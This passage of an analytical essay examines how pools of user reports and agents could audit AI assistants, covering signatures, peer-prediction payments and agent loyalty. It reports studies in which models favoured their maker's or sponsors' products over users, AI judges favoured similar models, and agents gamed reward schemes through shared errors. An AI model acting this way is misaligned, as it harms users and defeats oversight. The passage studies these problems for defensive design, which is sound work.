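Accepting reports only from paying customers would add little to the cost of faking them. At $20 a month each, the 21 fake members would cost the rival $420 a month. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through Facebook groups. The reviewers bought the product, posted a five-star review and got their money back. Because their purchases were real, they would have passed a proof-of-purchase check.

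Signed receipts give stronger protection against false reports. The provider attaches a digital signature to every reply. Anyone can check the signature with a published key, and it no longer matches if someone changes a word of the reply. A rival then can't invent a bad answer or edit a good one without detection. The rival can still subscribe and provoke the assistant into answering badly, but the provocation is visible if the signature covers the whole conversation.

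Signatures don't protect the pool from the provider itself, which can open any number of accounts and sign favorable conversations with them. To detect this, the pool needs evidence from outside the company, such as a bank's confirmation that a member paid. A provider might also be reluctant to sign conversations that show its mistakes. A project called TLSNotary has developed a method that doesn't need the website's help. An independent party takes part in the encrypted connection and can later confirm what the website sent.

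A pool can also give more weight to members whose past reports proved accurate. But people with a bad record can start again under a new name, a problem Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). The remedy is to distrust all newcomers until they have earned a reputation, which is unfair to the honest ones. A pool that did this would give little weight to people who joined because they had just been harmed.

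Accuracy is also hard to judge when harm is selective. If a provider cheats 2% of users, a victim's true report will disagree with nearly everyone else's. If the pool treated disagreement as error, it would gradually give less weight to reports from the victims it is meant to find. It should instead score reporters against later matched comparisons or against members in similar circumstances.

### Paying for honest reports

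*Peer prediction* is a method for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check whether they are true. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It treats each member's report as a forecast of another member's report and pays the first member according to the forecast's accuracy.

Suppose members think there is a 20% chance that an airline's assistant is exploitative. An exploitative assistant gives bad advice to 60% of customers and an honest one gives it to 10%, so the overall chance of bad advice is 20%. A member who gets bad advice should think it 60% likely that the assistant is exploitative, which makes the chance that another member also got bad advice 40% (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%). For a member who gets good advice, the chance that another member got bad advice is 15%.

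The pool pairs each member with another one at random. It turns a report of "bad" into a forecast of 40% and a report of "fine" into a forecast of 15%, and pays

payment = $1 − $1 × (x − p)²

where p is the forecast, and x is 1 if the partner reports "bad" and 0 if the partner reports "fine". If the partner is honest, the average payments are:

| What the member saw | Payment for reporting "bad" | Payment for reporting "fine" |
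|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | 76 cents | 70 cents |
| Good advice | 81 cents | 87 cents |

Telling the truth pays about 6 cents more in both cases, even though the pool never learns what either member saw. But this holds only if the partner is honest too. If all members agree to report "fine" whatever happens, each gets 98 cents, while honest members average 85. The provider would not have to bribe them, and no member would gain by breaking the agreement, because reporting "bad" when the partner always reports "fine" pays only 84 cents.

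Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a fix in 2013. In a simple version, two members report on several services. The pool pays them when their reports on the same service match, and deducts the same amount when their reports on two different services match. If every service has the odds in the example, honest members' reports match 76% of the time for the same service and 68% for different ones, so at $1 per match they earn an average of 8 cents. Members who always say "fine" match 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

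This version also fails when agents share errors. Suppose all the agents run on one model, which makes them report "bad" whenever a service's replies link to the company's shop, and that 20% of services include such links. The agents then agree every time about the same service and 68% of the time about different ones. They earn 32 cents, four times the reward for honesty, without examining the advice. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed in 2016 that such failures are unavoidable if participants can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe. They recommended spot checks by trusted evaluators, and found that using spot checks alone could require less checking than combining them with peer prediction.

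Peer prediction also rewards honesty very little when harm is rare. In the first scheme, the extra payment for honesty equals the square of the difference between the two forecasts, which is about 6 cents for a difference of 25 percentage points. If a provider harms so few people that the forecasts differ by only one point, the extra payment is a hundredth of a cent. Peer prediction is therefore best suited to common problems, and a pool would do better to spend its money on matched comparisons to detect selective exploitation.

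Money also influences agents only through whoever runs them. An agent's owner might care about a few cents per report, but its maker may stand to gain or lose far more from what the agent reports.

### Whom the agent serves

Many personal agents come from companies that sell AI, advertising or shopping services. Such a company could weaken a pool without forging anything if its agent were slower to recognise bad treatment by the company or one of its partners.

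In *DarkBench*, Kran and colleagues (2025) tested models from five leading developers for manipulative behaviour and found that some already favoured their own developer's products. Models can also favour sponsors. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put models in situations where the company's interests conflicted with the user's, and most of the models sacrificed the user's interests in at least some of them. In 83% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Hidden instructions had a similar effect in the airline experiment described earlier.

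These are laboratory results, and the instructions created the conflicts of interest. They show that models will often serve a sponsor if their operator asks them to, but not that today's personal agents do. There is also some evidence in the other direction. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah et al., 2025) found that AI shopping agents tended to penalize products labeled "sponsored". However, a label helps only if the agent can see it, and an agent's maker could build in a preference for a sponsor's products without any label.

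Consumer groups have focused on shopping. In January 2026 Google introduced a standard that lets AI agents connect to retailers and retrieve live prices, discounts and loyalty data. Lindsay Owens of Groundwork, the group behind the Instacart investigation, warned that combining chat logs with advertising data could make personalised pricing harder for shoppers to see (Swant, 2026, *Big Tech’s AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for ‘Surveillance Pricing’ Laws*). Hepner, of the American Economic Liberties Project, saw a conflict of interest in one company controlling the buying interface, sellers' access and the advertising. Ben Winters argues in the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* that agents get more data, trust and access than earlier tools but have less responsibility.

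Google told Swant that the claims about algorithmic pricing were inaccurate. It said the standard only keeps prices in its AI tools consistent with retailers' own listings, that merchants may not show higher prices on Google than on their own sites, and that its "Direct Offers" feature provides discounts. This addresses the fear of surcharges but not of unequal treatment, since shoppers who don't get a discount still pay more than those who do. Google did not explain what data determines who gets an offer. Megan Gray, a former FTC attorney, thought the new tool in Google's Gemini assistant would not differ much from existing search advertising and that it was too soon to call the tool egregiously deceptive.

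An agent may also share a provider's faults without any commercial motive. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. If an agent runs on the model it monitors, it may find that model's bad advice reasonable because it would have given the same advice.

Switching to a competitor's model removes this problem but can create the opposite one. Google competes with Anthropic, so Neon was not a disinterested auditor of Claude, though nothing suggests that Google tilted the findings.

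One legal remedy is the duty of loyalty that Van Loo and others have proposed for consumer agents. In a pool, this duty could require an agent to report on its maker exactly as it reports on any other provider. The pool could test this by giving the agent the same conversation twice, changing only the provider's name. The agent fails if it flags bad advice attributed to "Company A" but not the same advice attributed to its own maker. The test requires no access to the model's inner workings and could cover thousands of conversations, though a model might recognise its maker's style even without the name.

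Another remedy is the user-controlled agent described earlier, which runs an open-weight model independent of the provider on the user's own device. However, a small model on a phone may miss subtle exploitation that a stronger one would recognise.

A mixed pool would use models from several makers and investigate when they disagree. Suppose three models each misjudge 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in 2.8% of cases, but if they always make the same errors, it will be wrong in 10%. Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using varied models helps, but a unanimous verdict from five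 of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent judges. Important cases still need a human investigator.

### When honest providers fear the pool

Even a pool with honest members and loyal agents could make a good provider behave worse. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed how in *Bad Reputation* (2003), with the example of a car mechanic. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic did, but not which were necessary.

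Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to a customer and the wrong one costs $200. An honest mechanic who always does the right repair is worth $100 per visit, and a bad one costs $50 on average. Customers will come as long as they think the mechanic is less than two-thirds likely to be bad.

Suppose customers initially think there is a 40% chance that a mechanic is bad. A bad mechanic is twice as likely as an honest one to replace an engine, so one replacement raises their suspicion to 57% and a second raises it to 73%. An honest mechanic who gets two cars in a row that need new engines would lose all future business.

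After the first replacement, the honest mechanic therefore has a reason to give the next car a tune-up whatever it needs, because a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. But customers can predict this. A mechanic who gives everyone a tune-up is wrong half the time and costs them $50 on average, so they stay away once suspicion reaches 57%. A single engine replacement is then enough to end the business, so the mechanic has the same reason to avoid the first one. Customers who foresee this never come at all. If the mechanic cares enough about the future, the argument works however small the initial suspicion is.

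If a pool treats every voucher recommendation to a customer short of money as a warning sign, an honest airline might tell its assistant never to mention vouchers to those customers, even when a voucher is the best offer their ticket allows. The airline's statistics would improve, but some customers would lose money. An assistant that gives extra protection to users in crisis could also look discriminatory, and the provider might respond by making it give everyone the same bland answer.

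Something like this seems to have happened in medicine. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by surgeon and hospital. The states adjusted the rates for how sick patients were, but doctors could see risks the adjustment missed. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) concluded that doctors and hospitals became more likely to avoid sicker patients, whose outcomes worsened. Other researchers credit New York's reports with reducing deaths, so the overall effect is disputed.

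Ely and Välimäki found that such losses are avoidable when all parties have long-term interests. Subscribers who stay for years fit that description better than one-time users, and they can tolerate one suspicious recommendation and see how the next ten turn out.

User agents could also weaken the assumption that causes this problem, that other customers never learn whether a repair was necessary. An agent often knows the fare rules, the customer's plans and whether the customer used the voucher. If the agent records both the advice and whether it suited the customer, an honest airline can recommend vouchers to the people who need them. In medicine or law, the agent may be no better than the customer at judging what was needed. In those fields, the pool should give the provider a chance to explain a pattern before publishing it, and have a human expert review a sample of the cases.
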